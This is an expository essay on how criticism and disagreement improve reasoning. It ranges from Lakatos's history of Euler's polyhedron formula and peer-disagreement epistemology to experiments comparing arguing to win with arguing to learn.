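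A pupil refutes this at once with a small cube standing on a larger one, which gives 16 − 24 + 11 = 3. This solid does stretch flat, so the proof must fail at a later step. The uncovered part of the large cube's top is a ring, and a line from its inner edge to its outer edge doesn't cut it in two, so drawing that line at step 2 adds an edge but no face. The teacher adds another condition, and the theorem becomes: for a simple polyhedron in which every line drawn across a face divides that face in two, *V* − *E* + *F* = 2.

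The philosopher Gregory Currie states the pattern in logical terms. The original claim was that the formula holds for all polyhedra, and the improved theorem is that it holds for anything that satisfies the premises of the proof. When a counterexample seems to satisfy all the premises, the proof must depend on a hidden one, which somebody has to find and add. This makes the theorem longer and uglier. Lakatos counted 45 lines in the 1962 *Encyclopaedia Britannica*'s definition of an ordinary polyhedron.

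### Whose theorem is it?

Cauchy did not notice that his proof assumed anything about stretching. Lhuilier's frame alone shows only that the formula sometimes fails. The conditions in the improved theorem come from combining the proof with the frame, so the theorem belongs to neither man. Even someone who knows both an argument and the objection to it may fail to connect them. Lhuilier's own paper had a proof in one part and the exceptions in another, but he did not use the exceptions to find out what the proof assumed.

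The theorem also covers objects that neither side had argued about, such as a globe with a political map on it. Nobody in 1750 would have called that a polyhedron, but Cauchy's proof also works for curved faces and crooked edges, so the formula holds for the map, provided that no country or sea forms a ring.

Euler's claim about all polyhedra is still false, at least if the frame counts as a polyhedron. The criticism improved the view by refuting one version of it, and a defender who cared only about that version would have had no reason to welcome the criticism.

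Lakatos tidied up the history, as he acknowledged. His pupils need a few lessons to do what took mathematicians decades. For much of that time, by his own account, the mathematicians hushed up the counterexamples, dismissed them as monsters or merely listed them. His story is therefore better evidence that criticism can improve a view than that it usually does. The blog post *Lakatos as Dialectical Realist* (2009) accepts that mathematicians were right to single out the solids that satisfy Euler's formula, most of which can be deformed into a sphere, but doubts that proofs and refutations generally drive such changes in concepts.

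### Prover and Skeptic

Dutilh Novaes thinks this kind of cooperation is part of every deductive proof. In *A precis of the dialogical account of deduction* (2015), she describes a proof as a dialogue between two characters, Prover and Skeptic. Prover asks Skeptic to grant some premises and then derives further statements from them. Skeptic can grant a premise, give a counterexample to a step, or ask for an explanation of an unclear step. Prover wants to establish the conclusion, and Skeptic wants to prevent this, but only within limits.

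Their moves look opposed, but both want to know whether the conclusion follows and why. If Prover only wanted to avoid defeat, he would do best to take enormous leaps. He could ask Skeptic to grant the basic axioms of number theory and then announce Fermat's Last Theorem, a famously difficult result, as the next line. Skeptic could never produce a counterexample, because the theorem is true, but nobody would learn anything. By asking for an explanation, Skeptic makes Prover fill in the steps. Dutilh Novaes compares the two to the prosecution and defence in a trial, who compete in order to achieve justice. (In terms of her definition of adversaries, the characters' interests clash within the game, while the mathematicians who play them may want exactly the same thing.)

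An obvious objection is that a printed proof has only one speaker. Dutilh Novaes replies that mathematicians have built Skeptic's job into the rules for writing proofs, which require an author to answer objections before anyone makes them. A reader of her post argued that she was wrong if she meant that proofs are literally dialogues, and claiming very little if she meant only that it helps to think of them that way. She answered that a proof "is and is not a dialogue".

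Real examples make the model more convincing, and the abstract of a talk that Dutilh Novaes gave at the Collège de France lists several. Andrew Wiles announced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1993, but a referee's questions exposed a gap, which Wiles repaired the next year with Richard Taylor. Edward Nelson claimed to have proved that ordinary arithmetic contradicts itself, but withdrew the proof in 2011, within days of Terence Tao's pointing out the error. Another example is Shinichi Mochizuki's purported proof of the abc conjecture, a claim about the prime factors of two numbers and their sum. In 2018 Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix spent a week discussing it with him and concluded that a crucial step fails, but Mochizuki answered that they had misunderstood his theory.

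Prover and Skeptic can finish only if they agree about what counts as a gap. In *Prover-Skeptic Games and Logical Pluralism*, French treats the rules of inference as rules for this kind of dialogue, and people may play by different rules. Intuitionist mathematicians, for example, reject a proof that some number exists unless it provides a way to find the number. An argument may therefore satisfy one Skeptic but not another. According to Lakatos, mathematicians have also changed their standards several times, turning from arithmetic to geometry and back in search of certainty. People share even fewer standards outside mathematics, and Malthus could not have satisfied Ricardo just by filling in more steps.

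### Does the critic have to be a real person?

A prover who plays Skeptic to himself can raise only the objections he thinks of. Cauchy, for example, did not think to try a picture frame. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that people should hear objections from those who believe them, not just from their own teachers. He reasoned that the rejected opinion may be true or partly true. Even if it is wholly false, he thought, teachers and learners with no opponent to answer "go to sleep at their post" and forget the reasons for the truth they hold, and eventually what it means.

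Mill made an exception for mathematics, where he thought there were no objections to answer. When he wrote this, Lhuilier's objections had been in print for more than forty years. If even geometers could overlook a false assumption, Mill's argument applies more widely than he thought.

But Mill's argument is a better case for criticism than for having opponents. Lhuilier was trying to prove Euler's formula, and he found the hollow cube by looking at crystals. A geographer is also unlikely to learn much from her tenth conversation with someone who believes the earth is flat. Where everyone already agrees, Mill wanted teachers to replace the missing opponents with invented ones and give them the strongest arguments they could find.

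In Plato's *Gorgias*, Socrates says that he would be as glad to be refuted as to refute someone else. He considers being refuted the greater good, because it is better to be rid of a false belief yourself than to rid another person of one. As with Tom's change of mind, the person refuted benefits only if the refutation is sound. This kind of exchange also requires two willing people. Later in the dialogue, Callicles refuses to go on answering, and Socrates has to supply both the questions and the answers.

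The philosopher Agnes Callard defends this way of inquiring in *Open Socrates* (2025). In a lecture reported in the Harvard Gazette's *In era of bitter division, what would Socrates do?* (2023), she said of Socrates, "He's not trying to win. He's trying to find out." Her argument starts from William James's distinction between two aims, believing truths and avoiding falsehoods. Believing everything would achieve the first, and believing nothing would achieve the second. Callard thinks the aims conflict when one person pursues both, so she gives them to two people, one who asserts and one who tests. A trial also divides the work, but it needs a judge and jury to decide the result. According to the notes for the Voices of VR podcast episode *The Socratic Immersive Experience with Agnes Callard*, she thinks two inquirers can do without a moderator as long as both are open to changing their minds.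 A blogger's review, *Agnes Callard, Open Socrates* (2026), points out that this makes the method hard to put into a book, because a book cannot supply the second person.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Book Review: Open Socrates*, objects that the two aims do not conflict once people hold beliefs as probabilities. Even if someone has to either believe a claim or not, they are only trading one kind of error against another, as everyone does every day. He is right that there is no paradox. The squared error that measured Ruth's and Tom's accuracy penalizes too little confidence in a truth and too much confidence in a falsehood on the same scale. But Callard's division of labour could still be useful. Lhuilier had no trouble wanting both a proof and a list of exceptions, but he lacked someone to ask why the proof had not ruled out the exceptions.

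### When is a revision only an excuse?

A person who revises a view after every objection may be learning from his critics, or he may be refusing to admit that he was wrong. Lakatos's pupils run into this problem with an ordinary cylinder. It has no vertices, two circular edges and three faces (the top, the bottom and the curved side), so its total is 0 − 2 + 3 = 1. They can't agree on whether it meets the conditions of the improved theorem. One pupil proposes adding any condition that would exclude it. Another replies that "has at least 17 edges" would do. That condition would exclude the cylinder, but it has nothing to do with the proof, and it would also exclude the cube, which has 12 edges.

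A better revision explains the cases that caused the trouble and also applies to others. Take two U-shaped blocks, each with a total of 16 − 24 + 10 = 2, and glue them together at both ends to make a frame. The two blocks together had a total of 4. Each join removes two faces, and it removes as many vertices as edges, so the two joins bring the total down to 0. This explains why a tunnel lowers the total by 2. A hole in a face raises it by 1, as the small cube on the large one showed. For a solid with a single connected surface, Lakatos's pupils arrive at a formula that amounts to this, where *T* is the number of tunnels and *R* is the number of holes in faces:

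> *V* − *E* + *F* = 2 − 2*T* + *R*

| Solid | *T* | *R* | Total the formula gives | Total by counting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cube | 0 | 0 | 2 | 8 − 12 + 6 = 2 |
| Picture frame with slanting joints | 1 | 0 | 0 | 16 − 32 + 16 = 0 |
| Small cube on a larger one | 0 | 1 | 3 | 16 − 24 + 11 = 3 |
| Frame cut from a single board | 1 | 2 | 2 | 16 − 24 + 10 = 2 |
| Board with two square holes | 2 | 4 | 2 | 24 − 36 + 14 = 2 |

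The frame cut from a single board had puzzled the class because it satisfies Euler's original formula despite having a tunnel and ring-shaped faces. Now they can see that the effects of the tunnel and the ring-shaped faces cancel out. For the hollow cube, they add the totals of its two surfaces and get 4. The counterexamples have become ordinary examples. *A Formal Approach to Lakatosian Heuristics* (Baskent, 2012) lists this change as a step in Lakatos's method, along with the opening of new fields of inquiry.

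In his later work on science, Lakatos made this contrast into a general test. He called a series of revisions progressive if it predicted new facts and some of the predictions came true, and degenerating if it only accommodated each problem after it appeared. When Uranus strayed from the path that Newton's theory predicted, Urbain Le Verrier kept the theory and supposed that an unseen planet was pulling on Uranus. In 1846, astronomers in Berlin found Neptune within a degree of the position he had calculated. Le Verrier later tried the same approach with Mercury, whose orbit also differed slightly from the theory's prediction, but nobody could confirm that the planet he proposed existed, and Einstein eventually explained the orbit without one. Both revisions made predictions that could fail, and the second one did. If someone had then claimed that the missing planet was too faint for any telescope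 to detect, they would only have been protecting the theory.

The test is also useful where there is nothing to measure. In 1797 Kant and Benjamin Constant disagreed about whether it is wrong to lie to a murderer who asks where his intended victim is hiding. A defender of honesty could say that lying is always wrong except to murderers, but that exception covers only this case. Constant proposed instead that people owe the truth only to those who have a right to it. His principle also applies to a burglar who asks whether anyone is home, or an employer who asks about an illness, so critics can look for cases where it gives the wrong answer. Kant rejected it, holding that everyone owes the truth to everyone.

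Judging a revision by what it leads to takes time, and the philosopher Paul Feyerabend objected that Lakatos never said how long to wait. A geologist who applied the test to continental drift in 1940 might well have given up on it too early. Lakatos accepted that people can rationally keep a view that is doing badly, as long as they don't hide its record.

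## When should people who disagree meet in the middle?

A researcher may have good reason to keep working on a view that is doing badly, but that doesn't settle how strongly she should believe it when equally competent colleagues reject it. Many people instinctively want to meet in the middle, which they can do in their beliefs or in their actions.

Suppose two engineers, Nadia and Sam, advise a town on floods. Nadia thinks the river will soon rise four metres above its banks, and she wants a wall of that height. Sam thinks it won't rise and wants no wall. They could compromise on what to believe, each becoming less sure, or on what to do, keeping their opinions but supporting a plan both can accept.

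A compromise on what to believe may not support a compromise on what to do. If the wall costs $1 million and would prevent $10 million of damage, it is worth building as long as the chance of the flood is above 10 per cent. So if Nadia and Sam both settled on a 50 per cent chance, they should build the whole wall. Neither has any reason to want the middle plan, a wall two metres high, because it wastes money if Sam is right and the water goes over it if Nadia is right.

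### Equal weight

Philosophers mostly discuss compromise about belief, and they start with epistemic peers, people who are about equally well informed and competent on a question. The standard example comes from David Christensen and is retold by Cocchiaro and Trpin (2025) in *The puzzle of scientific disagreement*. Two friends who are equally reliable at arithmetic work out each person's share of a restaurant bill. One gets $43 and the other $45. It seems obvious that both should become less confident, since at least one has made a mistake and nothing shows which.

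In *Reflection and Disagreement*, Elga (2006) defends the equal-weight view, a general rule that people should give a peer's conclusion the same weight as their own. He argues that denying it leads to absurdity. Suppose you regard a friend as your peer, but whenever the two of you disagree, you think it 70 per cent likely that you are right. After a hundred disagreements, you would conclude that she had made about seventy of the mistakes and that you were the better judge, even though nobody had checked any of the answers.

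On the equal-weight view, the friends should average their credences, not their answers. Suppose one of them gives $43 a credence of 0.9 and $45 a credence of 0.05, and the other does the reverse. Averaging gives each figure 0.475 and leaves very little for $44. If they split the difference between their answers instead, they would settle on $44, which neither friend's calculation supports and nobody has a reason to believe.

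Elga considers two objections to his own view. The first, which he calls spinelessness, is that the view seems to require you to give up most of your convictions, because clever and well-informed people disagree about nearly everything interesting in politics and philosophy. The second is that if 99 peers have also considered a question, your own careful thinking seems to count for only a hundredth of the total. He answers that people in such disputes seldom regard their opponents as peers. Someone who disagrees with you about abortion probably disagrees about a dozen connected questions too, so in your view she has often been wrong on this subject. This answer lets people keep their convictions, but it also lets them discount the critics whose views differ most from their own.

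Weatherson (2013), in *Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise*, finds the equal-weight view hard to believe for a different reason. Anyone who holds it should become less sure of it on meeting a peer who rejects it. Such peers are easy to find, since views of this kind have received "largely negative attention", according to *More Hope for Conciliationism*. Elga later replied that any rule for weighing opinions has to exempt itself, because a rule that could recommend one of its rivals would give contradictory advice.

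### What happens to the evidence?

Kelly (2011), in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, objects that on the equal-weight view the evidence stops mattering once people have compared opinions. Suppose two people study the same evidence, which supports a credence of 0.2 in some claim. One arrives at 0.2, while the other misreads the evidence and arrives at 0.8. On the equal-weight view, both should move to 0.5, although only one of them made a mistake. In another of Kelly's cases, the evidence supports 0.3, but one person arrives at 0.7 and the other at 0.9. If they average their credences, the view implies that 0.8 is reasonable to believe, though nothing in the evidence supports it.

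Kelly proposes the total-evidence view instead. What people should believe depends on both the original evidence and what others have concluded from it, and neither always outweighs the other. Even someone who has read the evidence correctly should give some weight to the opinion of a peer who has misread it. Kelly imagines a mathematician who proves a conjecture and shows the proof to her colleagues one at a time, and each wrongly declares it unsound. She would be unreasonable to stay practically certain, because she knows that people who make mistakes in proofs often feel certain too. If only one colleague doubted it, though, a good proof should still count for a great deal. As the number of peers grows, their opinions count for more and can eventually outweigh the original evidence.

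Kelly is persuasive about what the evidence supports, but his view is hard to follow in practice. The person at 0.2 and the person at 0.8 both think they have read the evidence correctly. On Kelly's view, one of them should move much further than the other, but they can't tell which one without settling the question they disagree about. The equal-weight view is easier to apply because people can use it without deciding who is right, though Kelly objects to it for that same reason. People who have time can often avoid choosing between the two views by going back to the evidence, as the friends in the restaurant could by adding up the bill again.

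### Averaging or multiplying?

The people in Kelly's cases have the same evidence, but people who disagree often have different evidence. Meeting in the middle can then be a mistake, however much they respect each other. *Updating on the Credences of Others* (Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues, 2016) compares averaging credences with a rule that multiplies odds. The odds on a claim are the credence in it divided by the credence in its denial, so a credence of 0.8 corresponds to odds of 4 to 1.

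Suppose two geologists, Ines and Karl, want to know whether there is water under a field. Both start at 0.5, which is even odds. Ines studies rock samples and reaches 0.8. Karl surveys the field with radar and reaches 0.7. By moving from even odds to 4 to 1, Ines shows that she considers her samples four times as likely if there is water as if there isn't. Karl's odds are 7 to 3, so his survey is 7/3 times as likely if there is water. If the two pieces of evidence are independent, meaning that neither tells you anything about the other once you know whether there is water, their strengths multiply:

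4 × 7/3 = 28/3 ≈ 9.3

Odds of 9.3 to 1 correspond to a credence of about 0.90. For any two credences *p* and *q*, the rule gives

*pq* / (*pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)).

Averaging would give 0.75. Ines would then become less confident on learning that a colleague had found separate evidence for her own view.

| The two credences | Averaging gives | Multiplying the odds gives |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 0.7 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
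| 0.8 and 0.3 | 0.55 | 0.63 |
| 0.97 and 0.96 | 0.965 | 0.999 |

In the second row, Karl's survey counts against water while Ines's evidence counts for it, so both rules give a result between their two credences. Multiplying leaves it closer to Ines's because her credence is further from 0.5, which means her evidence is stronger. The last row is Christensen's example of a doctor who is 0.97 sure of a dose and learns that an equally qualified colleague is 0.96 sure. Christensen, who is on the conciliatory side, thinks the doctor should become more confident. Easwaran and colleagues point out that multiplying is just as even-handed as averaging, since the result is the same whichever person holds which credence. Giving a peer equal weight therefore doesn't require moving to the midpoint.

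Averaging can also produce opinions that neither party held. Suppose one person thinks each of two coins has a one in three chance of landing heads, and another thinks the chance is two in three. Both think the tosses are independent. If they average their credences in the four possible results, they will think that heads on the first toss makes heads on the second more likely (5/9, up from 1/2). Easwaran and colleagues treat this as an objection to averaging. But the result makes sense for someone who thinks that one of the two is right and doesn't know which, because heads on the first toss is then slight evidence that the person who thought heads more likely is right.

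Multiplying odds overstates the evidence when people share it. Suppose Ines and Karl's only evidence is a survey they have both read, which supports a credence of 0.8, or odds of 4 to 1. Multiplying their odds gives 16 to 1, or about 0.94, because it counts the survey twice. With more readers, multiplying would soon make everyone nearly certain.

Easwaran and colleagues correct this by dividing by the odds that the shared evidence alone supports. Here that gives odds of 4 × 4 ÷ 4 = 4, which is a probability of 0.8 again. If the old survey had supported only 0.6, and separate work had raised Ines to 0.8 and Karl to 0.7, the result would be about 0.86.

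To make the correction, Ines has to know how much of Karl's confidence comes from things she has already taken into account. Sometimes the number alone is enough. *Updating on the evidence of others* (2024) explains that for opinions about objective chance, such as how likely a particular coin is to land heads, multiplying the two people's opinions in effect adds the other person's evidence to one's own. In other cases, people usually have to ask each other for reasons.

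### Can rational people agree to disagree?

In 1976 the game theorist Robert Aumann proved that two people must have equal credences in a claim if three conditions hold. They must have the same prior, which means the same credences before either has seen any evidence. Each must revise those credences by the laws of probability. Their present credences in the claim must also be common knowledge, so that each knows the other's, each knows that the other knows, and so on without end. The result holds even if the two people have seen different evidence and never describe it to each other.

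Ines and Karl, for example, share a prior of 0.5, and each can work out from the other's credence how strong the other's evidence is, so both move to 0.90. If Karl announced a figure other than 0.90, Ines would take it as a sign that she had missed something and would revise again. They agree on a number higher than either began with, so the theorem does not support meeting at the midpoint.

The assumptions are demanding. If Karl had started at 0.2 because he had drilled a lot of dry holes, the same two pieces of evidence would take him only to 0.70, and he and Ines could keep disagreeing without either making a mistake. (It's debatable whether those dry holes should count as evidence that Karl ought to share with Ines, and some philosophers doubt that rational people can have different priors at all.) Each person must also be sure that the other reasons correctly. A lasting disagreement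 between people who know each other's opinions therefore shows that at least one assumption is false, but not which one or who is to blame.

Agreement also doesn't show that people have learned all they could from each other. Suppose Ines has seen how one coin landed, Karl has seen how another did, and they want to know whether the coins match. Each has a credence of 0.5 that they do. When they exchange credences, they find that they agree, but they learn nothing about the coins. They would have known the answer if they had told each other what they saw.

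### Bargaining over a difference of opinion

The town has to decide about its wall whether or not Nadia and Sam ever agree about the river. People usually negotiate over conflicts of interest, but in *Splitting a Difference of Opinion* (2018), Jan Albert van Laar and Erik Krabbe think that people can also negotiate when they disagree about whether a policy is any good. The parties stop trying to convince each other and look for a plan that is second best for both but that both prefer to a lasting conflict.

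People can shift from arguing to bargaining too early. Walton and Krabbe described a fallacy of bargaining, in which someone makes an offer when they owe the other side a reason. If Sam asks to see the flood records and Nadia offers to support his plan for a car park, she hasn't answered him. The shift makes sense when the parties have argued seriously and still disagree, a decision can't wait, and both understand that they are now making a deal.

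A deal is fair only if both sides give something up and both end up better off than they would be in deadlock. Neither should have got the other's consent by making threats or hiding what it knows. The people who will live with the result also need a say, and the families in the lowest houses may not be part of the negotiations. Even then, bargaining favours whoever can wait longer. If the rainy season starts next month, Nadia will concede more than Sam, whichever of them is right about the river.

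The two-metre wall would meet most of these conditions and still be a bad compromise. A better one is movable barriers, four metres high, which the town puts up only when the water at an upstream gauge passes a certain mark. This gives Nadia protection against the flood she expects, and it costs less than a wall, while Sam thinks the barriers will never be needed.

After they sign, Nadia still believes a flood is coming and Sam still believes it isn't. Van Laar and Krabbe warn against mistaking a compromise for a resolution. If the town writes in its next report that the engineers "concluded" that barriers were enough, readers will take the compromise for a finding, and whoever decides in twenty years whether to replace the barriers may not know that the engineers never settled their disagreement.

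### Does inquiry need people who won't budge?

Lougheed (2018), in *The Epistemic Value of Deep Disagreements*, argues that researchers often shouldn't move toward their opponents' views at all. Suppose a researcher has good reasons for a claim and then learns that her peers reject it. Lougheed thinks it is rational for her to keep believing it if she can reasonably expect this to benefit inquiry later. He also points to research suggesting that groups with varied ways of thinking solve some problems better than groups of more able people who think alike, and that a dissenting minority makes the majority think harder.

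His main example is Ignaz Semmelweis, a nineteenth-century physician who wanted to know why so many women died of puerperal fever after giving birth in hospital. Semmelweis linked the deaths to medical students who had come from examining corpses, and ordered them to wash their hands in chlorinated lime. Cases in his division fell to 1.27 per cent, but most of the medical profession rejected his explanation. Lougheed argues that if Semmelweis had moved towards his colleagues' opinion, he would probably not have written his book or defended his ideas so vigorously.

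People remember Semmelweis because he was right. The doctors who opposed him were steadfast too, and patients died as a result. To know whether steadfastness helps inquiry, one would also have to count the researchers who stuck to a view against their peers and were wrong. Semmelweis also had unusually strong evidence from his own wards, which on Kelly's view could justify a good deal of confidence without any appeal to future benefits. Lougheed answers that Semmelweis couldn't have known that he was the one judging the evidence correctly. That is fair, but it is a reason for Semmelweis to have had some doubt.

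Besides, Semmelweis could have doubted his theory and still fought for it. Christensen and Richard Feldman distinguish believing a theory from pursuing it, which means spending time on it, testing it and arguing for it in print. If Semmelweis had thought it only 20 per cent likely that washing hands prevented the fever, he would still have had good reason to make his students do it, because it took little effort and might save many lives. Christensen accepts that overconfidence may help people work hard on a theory, and that inquiry may benefit from this, but he denies that this makes their confidence rational.

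Lougheed replies that a future benefit to knowledge is as much a reason for belief as present evidence. But in a variant of a case he discusses, a researcher has good grounds for trusting her partner, an equally well-informed friend tells her that he is unfaithful, and her research will suffer if she starts to doubt him. Continuing to trust him would help her research, but that is no evidence that he is faithful. Lougheed excludes such cases by limiting his argument to beliefs that are part of the research itself, but he doesn't explain why the same benefit should justify a belief about fever and not one about a partner. Christensen's distinction handles both cases, since a future benefit gives the researcher a reason to keep working but has no bearing on whether the belief is true.

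### Ferguson and Giesecke in 2020

Cocchiaro and Trpin describe a conflict between two groups of philosophers. Epistemologists, who study knowledge and rational belief, often tell peers who disagree to move towards each other's views, while philosophers of science often praise scientists who don't. Their running example is a disagreement in the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic between Neil Ferguson, who led the response team at Imperial College London, and Johan Giesecke, who advised Sweden's public health agency. They disagreed about what proportion of infected people would die, and about whether severe measures such as closing schools would much change the number of deaths in the long run. Both kept to their views in public.

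Cocchiaro and Trpin look for an excuse that would free the two men from having to conciliate, and reject each one they find:

- Scientists never have identical training and evidence, so perhaps they are never peers. But people can be in equally good positions to judge a question without being copies of each other.
- The early data may have allowed more than one reasonable opinion. Even so, two different estimates of the same death rate can't both be accurate, so each man had reason to suspect his own.
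- Either could have decided that the other's mistake showed he was no peer after all. A student of mathematics could dismiss two winners of the Fields Medal in the same way.
- Ferguson said in April 2020 that most epidemiologists agreed with him. At that time much of the relevant research had not been through peer review, and the colleagues he had in mind may have shared his background and not reached their opinions independently.

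The last objection is double counting, which makes the multiplied odds unreliable. If fifty epidemiologists agree with Ferguson because they trust the same model, their agreement gives him little more support than the model alone does.

But Cocchiaro and Trpin also think that steadfast scientists can help their community by keeping several lines of research going and preventing early agreement on a false answer. Some of the evidence for this comes from mathematical models of research communities. They conclude that the pressures to conciliate and to stand firm are both real, and that no formula removes the conflict between them. The pressure to conciliate is stronger when the question is simple and factual and little new evidence is likely, while the pressure to stand firm grows when more evidence is on its way and the community gains from using different methods. Urgency and the scientists'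 values also affect the balance. So scientists may sometimes reasonably agree to disagree, and Ferguson and Giesecke "may very well have acted epistemically rationally".

Much of this puzzle goes away if believing an idea and pursuing it are separate. Each man could have moved his estimate towards the other's and gone on working with his own data and methods, and the community would have kept its variety of approaches. This leaves the psychological question of whether people will work hard on an idea they only half believe.

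Cocchiaro and Trpin's case also shows a danger in standing firm. The two scientists were advising people who had to act within weeks, while most of the benefit of varied research would come later. A minister who has to act that quickly needs to know how confident an adviser really is after considering his critics' arguments. Cocchiaro and Trpin themselves quote researchers who found that stricter measures would have significantly reduced the human toll in Sweden.

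### When the shared ground is missing

Ferguson and Giesecke could at least have agreed on what sort of data would show how deadly the virus was. In 1985 the philosopher Robert Fogelin argued that some people who disagree don't have even that much in common. As Lougheed reports, Fogelin thought that real argument requires shared beliefs and shared procedures for resolving disagreements. Without them a disagreement is "deep". The parties may accept all the same facts and still be divided, because each relies on a whole system of mutually supporting beliefs and ways of thinking. Fogelin gave abortion as one example, and concluded that such disagreements "are not subject to rational resolution".

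None of the rules for combining credences helps much when people disagree about what counts as a good reason. They seldom regard each other as peers, and they can't judge how strong the other's evidence is if they don't accept it as evidence.

Critics have answered Fogelin in several ways. Feldman thinks the rational response may be for both sides to suspend judgment about their frameworks. That would resolve the disagreement in a sense, but they would have to set aside the beliefs they use to judge everything else. Vesel Memedi suggests that a third party may be able to resolve a disagreement that the disputants can't, but the third party needs a framework too. Peter Davson-Galle accepts that some disagreements have no rational resolution but denies that they must involve whole frameworks, since people can be stuck over a single proposition.

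Andrew Lugg argued in 1986 that people can create shared ground by arguing, so they don't need to have it all beforehand. The history of science offers some support for this. Leibniz and the Cartesians disagreed about God, matter and method, but they agreed on what happens when two bodies collide, and that was eventually enough to change Malebranche's mind. It is harder to think of an agreed fact that would change someone's mind about abortion.

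Lougheed leaves open whether anyone can resolve deep disagreements and argues that they are useful either way. He mentions Michael Behe, a biochemist who attributes certain structures in cells to an intelligent designer rather than to natural selection. Lougheed thinks that biologists may explain their own views better because they have to answer Behe. Perhaps they do, but the benefit would come from the answers, and it gives nobody a reason to move towards Behe's opinion. The benefit also has to be worth the time spent answering him.

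People who cannot agree on a moral question may still agree on what to do. If a hospital's staff disagree about abortion, the hospital can let doctors refuse to take part as long as they refer the patient to someone who will treat her. Many people on both sides can work under that rule without changing their minds. But it is not a compromise for doctors who believe that referring a patient is itself a way of taking part.

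## Do people reason better when they argue to win or to learn?

Psychologists have had people who disagree about questions such as whether abortion is wrong discuss them with each other. They varied each person's goal in the conversation and measured the effect.

Fisher, Knobe and colleagues (2017), in *The influence of social interaction on intuitions of objectivity and subjectivity*, recruited 130 people online and paired each with someone who held the opposite view on at least three controversial issues, such as abortion and legalizing marijuana. Each pair discussed three issues by text, spending four minutes on each issue. The researchers told some pairs that the exchange was highly competitive and that their task was to outperform the other person. They told the rest that it was highly cooperative and that their task was to learn as much as they could.

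After each chat, participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that at least one side must be wrong, given that people held opposite views on the issue. The average was 4.24 among those trying to win and 3.39 among those trying to learn. Another 100 people, who rated the same issues without talking to anyone, averaged 4.44. So the difference came mostly from trying to learn, which made people less inclined to think that the question had one right answer.

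The difference persisted but was smaller when people only prepared for a conversation that never took place (4.76 versus 4.33). Both groups in that experiment were equally confident in their positions. The effect also remained with a promise of anonymity and a new, direct question about whether there was an objectively true answer.

None of this shows who reasoned better. Fisher and colleagues mention research in which people who thought a moral question had one right answer were less willing to change their minds, so the learners may have become more open. But someone who decides that a question has no right answer has less reason to keep looking for one. The instructions also combined cooperating with learning, and the experiments don't show which mattered.

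### Persuading a classmate or agreeing with one

Classroom studies come closer to measuring the quality of reasoning. In *Deliberation versus Dispute* (2009), Felton, Garcia-Mila and Gilabert studied about a hundred twelve-year-olds at a school near Tarragona, Spain, during eight lessons on energy and climate change. Three times, the pupils took a position on a question such as which energy sources the city should use. Some then tried to persuade a classmate who disagreed, some tried to reach agreement with such a classmate, and the rest worked alone. Before the lessons, every group averaged below 2 out of 10 on both tests described below.

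| What the pupils did | Knowledge afterwards (out of 10) | Quality of written argument afterwards (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to reach agreement (34 pupils) | 6.7 | 4.5 |
| Tried to persuade (31 pupils) | 5.3 | 2.9 |
| Worked alone (35 pupils) | 3.7 | 1.9 |

Pupils who sought agreement wrote better arguments than those who tried to persuade. The two groups' difference in knowledge could be due to chance, and so could the persuaders' lead over pupils who worked alone.

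The recordings suggest why. Persuaders made about twice as many bare assertions and denials, of the "I'm right and that's all" kind, as those seeking agreement. Two boys trying to persuade each other argued back and forth about radioactive leaks and acid rain until both said they would not change their opinion. A pair seeking agreement moved on from nuclear and fossil fuels to wind farms. When one boy objected that building them would mean cutting down trees, the other suggested windy places without trees.

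The scoring may have favoured the pupils who sought agreement, since it gave credit for admitting the drawbacks of one's own proposal, which they had been practising. Agreement is also a different goal from learning, because two pupils can agree when one of them gives in. Still, seeking agreement doesn't seem to mean avoiding objections. A related paper, *The Effect of Argumentative Task Goal on the Quality of Argumentative Discourse* (Garcia-Mila, Gilabert and colleagues, 2013), counted the forms of argument that pairs used. Pairs seeking agreement scored higher on five of the six forms that included a rebuttal. Felton, Garcia-Mila and colleagues (2015) found that students who argued to reach a conclusion also built more on their partners' ideas than students who argued to defend one.

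### What children keep to themselves

Younger children also respond to what is at stake. In *Children's reasoning with peers in cooperative and competitive contexts*, Domberg, Köymen and Tomasello (2018) gave 48 pairs of children aged five or seven a toy zoo in which each child owned half the cages. Each pair had to decide where to put each animal and say why. In the cooperative version, both children got a reward if every animal had a nice home. In the competitive version, only the child with more animals got one.

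Both age groups gave more reasons when they were cooperating. Reasons made up 24 per cent of what seven-year-olds said about the game when they were cooperating and 15 per cent when they were competing. Cooperating children also argued for their partner's cages about as often as for their own, while competing children favoured their own.

The competing children might not have noticed the reasons on the other side. To test this, Domberg and colleagues taught one child in each of 72 new pairs three good reasons, such as that a bear could use the alarm clock in one cage to tell when winter was over. They then seated the child so that all three reasons favoured the partner's cage. Seven-year-olds mentioned fewer of these reasons when competing than when cooperating, so at least some were holding back reasons they knew. A child who does this may win the game, but the partner doesn't hear the reason.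 Five-year-olds showed no reliable difference.

The harm probably depends on who is competing with whom, since partners competing against another group have no motive to hide good reasons from each other. In *Collaborative reasoning in the context of group competition* (Domberg, Tomasello and Köymen, 2021), children whose pairs competed against another group engaged more with each other's reasoning while decorating a doll's house but less while decorating a zoo.

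### Four cards on a table

These experiments compare one way of arguing with another. Other studies test whether arguing works better than thinking alone, often with a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason introduced in 1966. Four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other, show E, K, 4 and 7. Which cards must you turn over to check the following rule?

> If a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other.

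Many people choose E and 4. The right answer is E and 7, because an odd number behind the E or a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule. Nothing behind the 4 could break it, since the rule allows consonants to have even numbers too.

David Moshman and Molly Geil (1998) found that only 9 per cent of students solved the puzzle alone, while 15 of 20 groups of five or six solved it by discussion. A group could succeed simply because one member already knew the answer and convinced the others. But if 9 per cent of people can solve the puzzle, the chance that a group of five includes at least one of them is

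1 − 0.91⁵ ≈ 0.38,

and for a group of six it is about 0.43. Even if solvers always persuaded everyone else, fewer than half the groups should have succeeded. Discussion therefore seems to have helped some groups find an answer that none of their members had brought, and Moshman and Geil did observe such groups.

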